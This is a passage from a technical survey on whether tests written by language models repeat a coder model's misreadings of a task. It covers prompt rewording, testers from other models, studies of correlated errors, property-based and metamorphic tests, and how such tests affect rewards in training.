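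Two later systems for the same job, *EvoOtter* (2026) and *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), still use rewritten reports to get varied tests, although *EvoOtter* notes that a single prompt is much cheaper.

None of this measures whether the tests became more independent of a coder. The "at least one of ten" figure is also an upper limit, because someone still has to pick the correct test. Ahmed and colleagues chose a test by running the candidates against model-generated fixes, and the chosen test was correct for 63.0% of reports. This method relies on agreement between generated code and generated tests, so it could miss a misreading that both share.

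One of their results seems to conflict with the case for hiding code. Adding a draft fix to the report gave Claude its best score from any single prompt, 42.5%, up from 39.9% with the original report. But that score covers both good and bad drafts, whereas Konstantinou and colleagues looked only at programs they knew to be wrong.

Konstantinou and colleagues also reworded the tasks, using three deliberately weakened versions of each MBPP description. With the code hidden, tests from these versions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. For some models, a weakened description worked better than the original. Wording clearly affects the tests, but the best wording is hard to predict.

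Other evidence is less direct. *Code Roulette* (2025) reports that typos, synonyms and paraphrases in the prompt change the code a model writes, but it compares only the structure of the programs, and two programs with quite different structures can still misread the prompt in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and three prompting strategies, but it examines whether programs fail together, not whether tests share the programs' errors.

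These rewording results all come from one-off generation, so we have to use the earlier model to work out how rewording would affect a consensus reward. Suppose the original wording leads to a misreading in 75% of tests, as in the "at most n" example, and each of three rewordings leads to it in 20%. If the tester draws equally from all four wordings, about 34% of its tests contain the misreading. The majority is then right, so the reward favours the correct programs.

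Varying the prompt works only if the rewordings keep the original meaning. A model that has already misread "at most n" may rewrite it as "below n", and every test based on that version will repeat the misreading. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can remove necessary information. Rewordings from the model in training are therefore least reliable on the tasks it misreads, which are the tasks that need them most.

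## How much does a test writer from another model add?

A model that writes both the code and the tests can misread a task the same way in both, however it is prompted. A developer can instead have a different model write the tests, perhaps one from another company, in the hope that it misreads different tasks. The benefit depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap on finished programs, multiple-choice answers and, in a few cases, tests. None of these experiments involved training a coder on another model's tests, so they show how independent a tester might be at the start of training, but not how independent it stays.

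### Programs from twelve models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues, has the broadest comparison. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in five languages under three prompts: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, but none of the largest frontier models. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on a much larger test suite.

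They then simulated voting by groups of three or five programs, where a group passes a test if most of its members do. Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the gain expected under independence that voting achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (V − A) / (I − A)

Here A is the average reliability of the programs in the group, V is the reliability of their vote, and I is the reliability the vote would have if the programs failed independently. Reliability is the share of problems on which every test passes. An effectiveness of 1 means voting improved reliability as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means it didn't improve reliability at all.

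Across all groups, effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to roughly 0.95. The table compares groups that share a model, language or prompt with groups that mix them.

| | 3 programs, same | 3 programs, mixed | 5 programs, same | 5 programs, mixed |
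|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helps far more than mixing prompts. Ahmed and colleagues reported gains from rewording the problem statement. The small effect of prompts here doesn't contradict that result, because these prompts changed how a model approached the problem and kept the statement the same.

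The benefit also depends on which models are paired. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the best pair, with an effectiveness of 0.59 for three programs and 0.69 for five. Effectiveness was negative for one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with five programs, so the vote did worse than its average member.

Nogueira and colleagues also gave each pair of faulty programs a score, Z, which is how many standard deviations the number of shared failures is above what independence predicts. Z averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Pairs from the same model scored higher than pairs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the prompt made a difference of only 0.03.

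Part of the rise in Z on edge cases comes from using more tests, because Z equals φ × √(T − 1), where φ is the correlation defined earlier and T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, a Z of 2.04 means a φ of about 0.68. With about 20 edge cases per problem, a Z of 3.39 means a φ of about 0.77. Failures are probably more correlated on edge cases, but the difference is smaller than the two Z scores suggest.

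When the researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand, they found that overlapping failures were an imperfect guide to overlapping misreadings. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same cause: they relied on totals such as the dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. On another problem, many programs failed the same tests because they were too slow for large inputs. A test writer that would have written equally slow code can still catch this fault, because the expected output is still right. Contest problems are unusually precise, so these results are weak evidence of how different models read a vague request.

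### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 69 combinations of agent system (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini or OpenCode), model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. The other 21 produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

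Changing the agent system did little to prevent identical failures. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different systems, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs (65%) from the same system. Given these counts, 16 of the 21 faulty programs must have failed on exactly the same inputs, and two others must have shared a different set of failing inputs.

Most of the common failures came from a geometric shortcut. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three and can be much larger when the triangle is flat. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the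 points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't. A tester that took the same shortcut would expect the same wrong answer.

The shortcut is a misunderstanding of a clear requirement. Ron and colleagues did find an ambiguity in how to compare angles near a threshold, but it affected fewer programs.

They also report a clear benefit from redundancy. When three programs voted, the mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful in practice.

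But much of the fall in the mean comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. Without it, the mean for single programs would have been about 173. The other two members of a trio can easily outvote such a program, but voting helps much less when two members share a mistake. The trios that failed at all did so about 416 times on average, and none failed more than 419 times, so nearly all of them failed on almost every input that exposes the shared mistake. Voting worked here because only about a third of the programs had that mistake.

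### Do stronger models share fewer errors?

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models fail in more distinctive ways. The pair of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a Z of 0.80, compared with 2.40 for the weaker pair of Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. This suggests the problem will shrink as models improve.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

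More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, and the effect was larger when both models were accurate. Sharing a developer added only about 2 points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. Kim and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and agreement when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

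The two studies measure different parts of the same problem. For a test to accept a wrong program, the tester must also be wrong on that input, and it must expect the same wrong output. So for a given test input,

false agreement rate = P(tester wrong, given coder wrong) × P(same wrong output, given both wrong)

Z concerns the first factor, how often the tester fails where the coder fails, because it counts shared failures without comparing the wrong outputs. Kim and colleagues measured the second, how often the two wrong outputs match. These factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose a weak tester is wrong on 80% of the inputs a weak coder gets wrong, and its output matches the coder's in 40% of those shared failures. The false agreement rate is 32%. If a stronger pair has factors of 50% and 70%, the rate is 35%, even though the tester fails on a smaller share of the inputs the coder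 gets wrong.

The tasks also differ in how many wrong answers are possible. A multiple-choice question has only a few, and the question writer usually makes some of them tempting. A strong model that rules out the silly options is more likely to choose a tempting one. A faulty program can return almost anything, but one that follows a particular misreading of the problem will tend to return a particular wrong output, which makes this case more like multiple choice. Some of the weaker models' shared failures weren't misreadings. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow in the same way. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none.

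More recent results make it hard to count on improvement. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, 280 sequences of 20 requests, each drawn from the history of a real Python project. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of the sequences, and all ten failed to complete another 16%. If the models failed independently, we would expect each outcome in fewer than one of the 280 sequences. The stronger models completed more of the requests that the weaker models failed, rather than failing on different requests. This is evidence that the first factor is still high among frontier models.

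On the second factor, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Their general preferences among the options would produce a match only 27% to 38% of the time. These findings agree with Kim and colleagues' much larger study but add little evidence, because each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions and the result for the largest Claude model was not statistically significant.

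The multiple-choice results suggest that choosing a test writer from a different company guarantees little independence. The programming results show that some pairs of models are much more independent than others, so it's worth measuring how much a pair's errors overlap on a sample of tasks with known answers before training starts.

### Judging another model's answers

A model can also check work by reading it and deciding whether it is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models in this role. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge, but not programming. They measured the usefulness of a verifier by

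verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

For the reasoning models from Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain was largest when the verifier came from a different family of models, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked its own answers. The more similar two models' written solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Training for reasoning widened the difference by making Qwen models accept more of their own wrong answers and get better at checking other families' answers.

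Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking gains little because these models already check their work while solving a problem. They found signs of this in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If a model misses an error in this first check, it will probably miss it in a second.

These results favour using a model from another family, but they may overstate the benefit for test writing. The verifiers saw a complete solution before judging it, so some of their bias could come from accepting reasoning similar to their own. A test writer that never sees the program can only repeat errors it would make on its own, which removes one reason for using another family.

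The advantage is also hard to find in code review. Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 2,180 implementations written by all ten, half of them wrong. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven models, including all the Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer accepted correct code at a rate more than 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong code. Switching to another company's reviewer mainly changed whether the mistakes were accepting wrong code or rejecting correct code.

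### Tests written by the same model or another

The closest comparison of test writers comes from software repair. When a programming language or library changes, an old program may still run but return different results. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models repair programs after such changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. The models also wrote test inputs from the release notes, and running the original program on the old version gave the expected outputs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, separately wrote inputs without seeing any program. The table gives the share of each model's wrong repairs that passed the tests.

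| Model that wrote the repairs | Wrong repairs | Accepted by its own tests | Accepted by GPT-5.6 Luna's separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 176 | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 109 | 33.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92 | 32.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Luna's tests seem to work well because Luna is good at writing them, rather than because they come from another model. The first three rows alone would strongly favor an outside tester, but in the last row both sets of tests come from Luna, and they let through just as few of Luna's own wrong repairs. The weaker models often wrote no valid tests. Qwen3-8B wrote valid tests for only 30 of 73 tasks, and a program with no extra tests to pass is easily accepted.

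To separate the effect of independence from the test writer's skill, Chen and colleagues looked at the 21 tasks for which every model had written valid tests. Wrong repairs passed 16.1% of the time when the same model had written the tests and 18.7% of the time when a different one had. A benefit from independence should be easiest to see in this comparison, but none appeared. However, the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data, and 21 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

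Unlike in training with generated tests, the old program supplied the expected outputs here, so a model's misunderstanding could affect only which inputs it chose. If the models had also written the expected outputs, a shared misreading could have made those wrong too, and a test writer from another model might have helped more.

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) compared how well models from two companies strengthened existing test suites. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five initial suites for each of four Python modules. Software then planted small faults in each module, one at a time, and recorded which ones each suite missed. Starting from identical suites, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra separately wrote more tests to catch the missed faults.

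Claude's extra tests caught 78% of the missed faults on average. GPT's caught 18 percentage points more (95% interval: 4 to 35 points). But 39 of the 66 additional faults that GPT caught came from a single run in which one of Claude's replies broke a formatting rule and another hit the limit on output length. Leaving out that run reduces the difference to 13 points. In an earlier experiment, a lower length limit had cut off Claude's replies without warning and produced an apparent advantage for GPT with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Almost all of that advantage disappeared when Otterson corrected the error.

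Even a well-established advantage here would not show that the second model catches misreadings. The procedure treats the original code as correct and discards any test that fails on it. Suppose the code contains the "at most n" misreading and uses < where it should use ≤. A test that expects the right output at the boundary fails, so the procedure discards it. If the planted fault then changes < to ≤, the "faulty" program is the correct one, and the critic gets credit for writing a test that rejects it. Catching planted faults measures how thoroughly the tests check what the code currently does, which is useful only if the code is right.

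### What changes inside a training loop

A second model need not be expensive. In Otterson's experiment, GPT's critic work cost $2.01 in total and Claude's cost $11.14, mainly because Claude wrote nearly seven times as much. The initial suites cost about 11 cents each. A tester that sees only the task can write its tests once, before training begins. At 11 cents each, suites for the 103,280 problems that Lin and colleagues generated would cost about $11,000. If the tester must see each new program, it has to write a new suite for every answer. A run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero produces about 5.3 million answers, so the suites would cost nearly $600,000. These figures are rough because the price of a suite depends on the model and the length of the code.

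A weaker test writer produces more tests that fail correct code, and these errors accumulate across a suite. If each test independently has a 5% chance of a wrong expected output, a correct program passes an eight-test suite only 66% of the time. Real suites can be much worse. Cuadron and Gupta found that correct human-written code passed the suites written by their models only 30% to 56% of the time.

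In the same study, when agents were wrongly told that their work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds ended with code that still passed. False alarms can do more harm in training, where a correct program can be penalised for failing a test. If the test's expected output is arbitrary, every program in the group probably fails, which only wastes computing time. But if the expected output matches a misreading, the programs that share that misreading earn the reward. Systematic false alarms like these are therefore more dangerous than random ones, even at the same rate.

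For a company training one of the strongest models, any outside tester may well be less capable than the coder. GPT-OSS alone was fully correct on 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, the most reliable pairing, reached 97%. Kim and colleagues found a similar limit when they used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated weaker models, because the grader accepted wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

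Rewarding a coder for passing tests from a fixed tester encourages it to copy the tester's errors. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with two possible readings. The coder usually misreads 30 of them, and a fixed tester from another model always misreads 20, with 10 tasks in common. At the start, the tester accepts about a third of the coder's misreadings. If training continues until the coder passes every test, the coder misreads the same 20 tasks as the tester, and the tester accepts all 20 misreadings.

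| Tasks | Number | Coder's usual reading before | Coder's reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misreads | 60 | right | right |
| Only the coder misreads | 20 | wrong | right |
| Only the tester misreads | 10 | right | wrong |
| Both misread | 10 | wrong | wrong |

The coder now misreads 20 tasks instead of 30, but it has learned 10 new errors. The false agreement rate has risen from 33% to 100%, so the same tester can no longer detect or correct any of the coder's errors. The coder's error rate now equals the tester's, regardless of how much their errors overlapped at the start. Over a long training run, then, the tester's accuracy may matter more than its initial independence.

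Real training would probably stop short of this, because a coder learns nothing from a task on which all its programs fail. It can pick up or lose a misreading only if it sometimes produces the other reading, or if it generalises from similar tasks. The grading results from Kim and colleagues show that a coder has an incentive to copy a tester's errors, but no models were trained, so the results don't show how much a coder would copy them. Training on an answer key from a model without the misreading tests the more hopeful case, where the coder has an error to unlearn and none to pick up.

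A developer can watch for copied errors by measuring the coder on a third model's tests that are kept out of the reward. If the coder passes more and more of the tester's tests while its results on the third model's tests stall or fall, it may be learning the tester's mistakes. This check still misses any misreading that the tester and the third model share.

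## Can property-based and metamorphic tests catch a misreading?

An ordinary test misses a shared misreading because the tester works out the expected output from the same wrong interpretation. Property-based and metamorphic tests replace the expected output for each input with a rule that every correct program must obey, which a computer checks on many inputs. A tester that has misread the task can still state some rules correctly, but only a few of those would expose a program with the same misreading. Models also often write false rules.

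### How the two kinds of test work

Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. The author of a test supplies a generator, which produces inputs, and an oracle, which accepts or rejects each output. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define the goal as follows, where f is the program, pre picks out the valid inputs and P is the property:

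for every input x, if pre(x) holds, then P(x, f(x)) holds

In a test of a sorting function, the generator draws random lists of integers, the computer runs the function on each one, and the oracle checks that the output is in ascending order. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing, tries 100 inputs by default. If an output is out of order, Hypothesis shrinks the input by trying smaller and simpler lists until it finds a minimal one that still fails.

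One rule rarely specifies a task fully. For example, a function that always returns an empty list passes a test that only checks whether the output is in order, so the test also needs to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two or more runs of a program. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: choose a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the program on both, and check the relation between the outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that sin(1) and sin(π − 1) are equal.

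The two methods overlap because a property-based test can generate the source inputs and use a metamorphic relation as its property. Naziri and colleagues estimate that 21% of the property-based tests Claude Opus 5 wrote for them mainly checked such a relation.

### Which rules separate two readings

The table gives six rules that a tester might write for the earlier task, "count the values in the list that are at most n". In this example, the coder reads "at most" as "less than".

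| Rule | Program that counts values at most n (right) | Program that counts values less than n (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the list leaves the count unchanged | passes | passes |
| Adding the same constant to every value and to n leaves the count unchanged | passes | passes |
| Raising n never lowers the count | passes | passes |
| Adding a copy of n to the list raises the count by one | passes | fails |
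| Adding a copy of n to the list leaves the count unchanged | fails | passes |
| If n is the largest value in the list, every item counts | passes | fails |

The first three rules are true and can catch slips in the code. A program that skips the first value, for instance, breaks the reordering rule. But the rules hold under both readings, so testing them on more inputs will never expose the misreading.

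The rule "adding a copy of n raises the count by one" does expose the misreading. But the tester has to know what "at most" means to write this rule, and a tester that reads it as "less than" would write that the count stays the same. That rule accepts the wrong programs and rejects the right ones, just as the wrong expected output did.

The last rule also exposes the misreading. On the list [3, 5, 5] with n = 5, the right program returns 3 and the wrong one returns 1. A tester with the misreading might still write this rule, because writing it requires only treating n as the top of the range, not turning "at most" into a comparison. The tester might also write "if n is above every value, every item counts", which holds under both readings.

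A property therefore catches a misreading only if code written from the correct reading satisfies it, code written from the wrong reading breaks it, and the tester can derive it without relying on the misread phrase. Many standard properties fail the second condition, including the popular round-trip property, which requires that decoding an encoded message return the original. If the coder misreads the message format and uses the same wrong format to encode and decode, the code still passes.

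Whether a test catches the misreading also depends on how the generator chooses inputs. Suppose it draws five values and n at random from 1 to 1,000. The chance that n equals the largest value is 0.1% per draw, so 100 draws include such a case less than 10% of the time. A careful tester would set n to the list's maximum. The rule about adding a copy of n avoids the problem because it produces a distinguishing input every time.

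For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked nine models to expose them with property-based tests based on the documentation. The models found between 42% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. When the models wrote ordinary example-based tests instead, 59% of a sample of failures came from a wrong expected value. With property-based tests, the main causes of failure were discarding the inputs that trigger the bug (31%) and drawing values from too narrow a range (31%).

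This is evidence that using properties helps the tester avoid some mistakes in working out expected outputs. But the planted bugs contradicted written documentation in finished libraries, so we can learn little from the experiment about a tester that has misread its instructions. Such a tester could also build the misreading into the input generator, for example by treating lists that contain n as a confusing special case and discarding them.

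When a tester has misread a task, its properties make a correct program more likely to pass than one that shares the misreading only if more of them expose the misreading than enforce it. Suppose the tester writes five properties, each with a 10% chance of exposing the misreading, a 20% chance of enforcing it, and a 70% chance of holding under both readings. If a program must satisfy all five, one that shares the misreading passes 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a correct one passes 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The false agreement rate on these tasks is 59%, compared with 100% for a tester that always writes the wrong expected output, but programs that share the misreading are still more likely to be rewarded than correct ones.

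### Is checking independent, or only easier?

The case for expecting independence is that checking an answer often takes simpler reasoning than producing one. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, built the Property-Generated Solver on this idea, to stop a model's tests from repeating the biases in its code. It repairs finished programs and doesn't train any model. A Generator writes a program, and a Tester, which can be the same model, then does the following:

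1. It writes five properties from the task description and turns them into executable checks.
2. It discards any check that contradicts the public examples supplied with the task.
3. It writes 64 inputs and runs the program on them.
4. From the inputs that break a property, it picks the one with the fewest tokens and sends it to the Generator, along with the program's output and the broken property.

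The Generator revises the program and the cycle repeats, up to five times.

Properties gave the Generator better feedback than examples did. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, one revision after seeing a failed example raised the share solved from 28.1% to 32.0%. Describing the same failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. Across the whole benchmark, the full system raised the share solved by a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 64.4% to 76.5%. Self-Edit, an earlier method in which a model revises its code after seeing test results, reached 73.6%.

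Much of this gain depends on the public examples, which are ground-truth tests. When He and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, unfiltered properties contributed 1.3 percentage points, and discarding those that contradicted the examples contributed another 3.1. When the researchers inserted the filtered checks into the initial programs, the checks missed about half of the wrong answers. The share of programs that passed stayed the same, so the checks seem to have failed few correct programs.

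To show that checking a program is easier than writing one, He et al. had the same model do both on 100 LiveCodeBench problems. It wrote a correct program for 63.0% of them and a property check that distinguished correct from incorrect solutions for 87.0%. On the 34 hard problems, the figures were 32.4% and 76.5%. They argue that this gap lets properties break a "cycle of self-deception".

The model failed to write a program for 37 problems and a working check for 13. This gap doesn't establish independence, because the totals don't show how many problems were on both lists. The overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 13 problems, so φ could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50. If the failures were fully independent, the expected overlap would be about 4.8. But both kinds of failure were more common on hard problems, and if they were independent within each level of difficulty, the expected overlap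 would be about 6.6. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, which suggests that the failures are positively correlated.

Even if every problem with a failed check also lacked a correct program, 24 of the 37 problems without a correct program would still have a working check, because the check is an easier task. But it is easier because it avoids a hard computation. For example, a model that can't factorise a number can still check a list of factors by multiplying them together. Most of the 37 failures were probably failures of method rather than misreadings, since contest problems are usually worded precisely. A misreading is different, because the program and the check both start from the same misread sentence, and in the "at most n" task there is no hard computation to avoid.

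He and colleagues also tried different models as the Tester. With DeepSeek-R1 as the Generator, the system solved 76.5% of LiveCodeBench when the same model was the Tester, 76.1% with Qwen3-30B and 74.9% with Qwen2.5-Coder. They take this as a sign that the method doesn't suffer from shared biases. If shared misreadings had caused many of the failures, a Tester from another family should have done better than DeepSeek-R1. But we would also expect this result if the benchmark contained few misreadings to catch.

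### Training a model to write checks

*HarnessLLM* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) puts the tester inside a training loop. The tester sees the task and a program, then writes a test harness, which is code that generates inputs and accepts or rejects each output. The harness can compare the output with a fixed expected value or with the output of a second solution that the tester writes, or it can check properties. A misreading of the task can easily carry over into the expected value or the second solution.

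The training data consisted of 12,043 sets of a task, a correct program and a faulty program. The correct programs came from existing collections of solved coding problems. Small models wrote the faulty ones, which passed the examples in the problem statement but failed at least one other test. After some initial fine-tuning on harnesses from a larger model, the tester trained by reinforcement learning with this reward:

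- 1 if the correct program passes the harness and the faulty program fails it
- 0.1 if the harness doesn't achieve this, but its inputs are all valid and at least one makes the two programs give different outputs
- 0 otherwise

In the "at most n" example, a harness that applies the largest-value rule to suitable inputs gets a reward of 1. A harness that requires the count to stay the same when n is added accepts the faulty program and rejects the correct one, so it gets only 0.1, for its choice of input. This reward teaches the tester the right reading because the correct program acts as an answer key. Liu and colleagues list the need for a correct program as a limitation and suggest weaker sources of truth as future work.

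They compared the harnesses with tests that use fixed expected outputs, training Qwen3-4B on each with the same reward. The table gives the share of attempts in which the tests failed the faulty program and passed the correct one.

| Faulty programs | Fixed expected outputs | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, written by a model used in training | 65.1% | 69.9% |
| Codeforces, written by a model used in training | 72.2% | 74.4% |
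| LiveCodeBench, written by Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 37.2% |
| Codeforces, written by Qwen3-14B | 32.4% | 37.9% |

The harnesses did better mainly because their inputs exposed the fault more often. In the first row, 79.1% of harnesses included an input that did so, compared with 68.4% of the fixed-output tests. With such an input, the harnesses gave the right verdict 88% of the time and the fixed-output tests 95%. This is evidence that the harnesses had better coverage, but not that they checked the output more accurately.

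Ground truth was also important for making the harnesses valid. The correct program failed 46.9% of the harnesses on Codeforces before reinforcement learning and 19.1% afterwards. Liu and colleagues then used the trained tester to choose among eight programs from Qwen3-32B, which raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 63.5% to 69.5%. With the fixed-output tester, the score was 67.5%. They didn't train a coder on the harnesses.

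### How often model-written rules are false

A false rule can look convincing. Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?*, describe a test that required a NumPy function for running totals to return output with the same shape as its input, which the documentation promises only in certain cases. With their best combination of prompt and model, which used GPT-4, 42% of the generated tests ran without errors and passed on the real library.

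Newer agents run their tests and revise those that seem wrong. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% that the model had ranked highest, and judged 56% valid. One rule it tested was that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. The function sometimes didn't, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because it can also give dates in the Julian calendar.

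Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten larger systems, including compilers and databases. Only 9 of the 30 failures they sampled from its finished tests (30%) were real bugs, compared with 4 of 30 (13%) for the older method from Vikram and colleagues, which doesn't run its tests. The samples are too small to show that one method is better. Careful filtering helped a great deal in a separate bug hunt, where a model discarded likely false alarms and the researchers read each remaining candidate before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected 3, and the rest were pending.

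These percentages can't be used directly to predict false alarms in training, because they depend on how many bugs the software contains. Suppose a set of properties fails 60% of wrong programs and 10% of correct ones. If 1% of programs are wrong, only 6% of the failures come from wrong programs. If half are wrong, as could easily happen in training, 86% do. The rate that matters for a reward is how often correct programs fail, which is 10% in both cases.

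In *MR-Coupler*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this for metamorphic tests. They had four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, write tests for 100 Java methods whose current versions they assumed to be correct. With direct prompting, 10.8% to 20.7% of the runnable metamorphic tests failed on this code. With the researchers' own system, 5.5% to 14.2% failed. The system gives the model pairs of related methods, such as one that encrypts and one that decrypts. It then keeps only the tests that pass more often on the original code than on a deliberately broken copy, or that always pass on both.

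Like the procedure in Otterson's experiment, this filter relies on the original code being right. If that code counts values less than n, the rule "adding a copy of n raises the count by one" always fails, so the filter discards it.

A model asked to repair a false relation may fix only the cases it has seen. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a model-written test relied on the rule that adding spaces to the end of a YAML file never changes its content, which is false for some blocks of text. After ChatGPT revised the test, the false alarms matching the examples it was given disappeared, but others remained.

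Some fields have metamorphic relations that are provably valid, and *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) gives mathematical optimisation as a rare example. For instance, loosening a spending limit can never lower the highest achievable profit. Even there, someone has to read the task correctly to know that a number in it is an upper limit on spending.

### What false alarms do to the reward

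If a program must satisfy every rule to earn its reward, a single false rule can deny the reward to a correct program, and the risk grows quickly with the number of rules. Assuming false alarms are independent, a correct program passes five metamorphic tests about 75% of the time at the lowest false alarm rate from Xu and colleagues, 5.5%. At their highest rate, 20.7%, it passes all five only 31% of the time.

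A developer could instead reward the share of rules that a program satisfies. A false rule that every program fails lowers all the rewards equally, so it doesn't affect the advantages. A single rule that separates the readings is enough to determine which one training favors. Suppose six of eight programs have the "at most n" misreading, four rules hold under both readings, and a fifth exposes the error. The correct programs get a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as with ground-truth tests. But if the fifth rule enforces the misreading, the correct programs get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58.

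False rules, like wrong expected outputs, do the most harm when some programs satisfy them. If the Easter rule supplied the reward, a program that ignored the request for Julian dates and always returned a Sunday would score higher than one that followed the instructions. With repeated training, the coder could learn to ignore such requests. A bug hunter can ask the maintainer whether the behaviour was intended, but a training loop updates the model before anyone checks.

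Rules can also be true but too weak to catch a wrong program. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the first three rules in the "at most n" table. A coder trained only on rules like these could earn full marks without counting anything, so properties would need to supplement other tests.

None of these studies trained a coder on properties written by a model. The nearest case uses formal verification, where software proves that a program meets a mathematical statement. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a larger Qwen3.6 model. To verify a program, the software must prove a set of separate claims, called proof obligations. The reward was the weighted share of these that the program met. On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, the share of generated code that passed verification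 rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. This partial reward also did better than an otherwise identical one that gave credit only for a complete proof.

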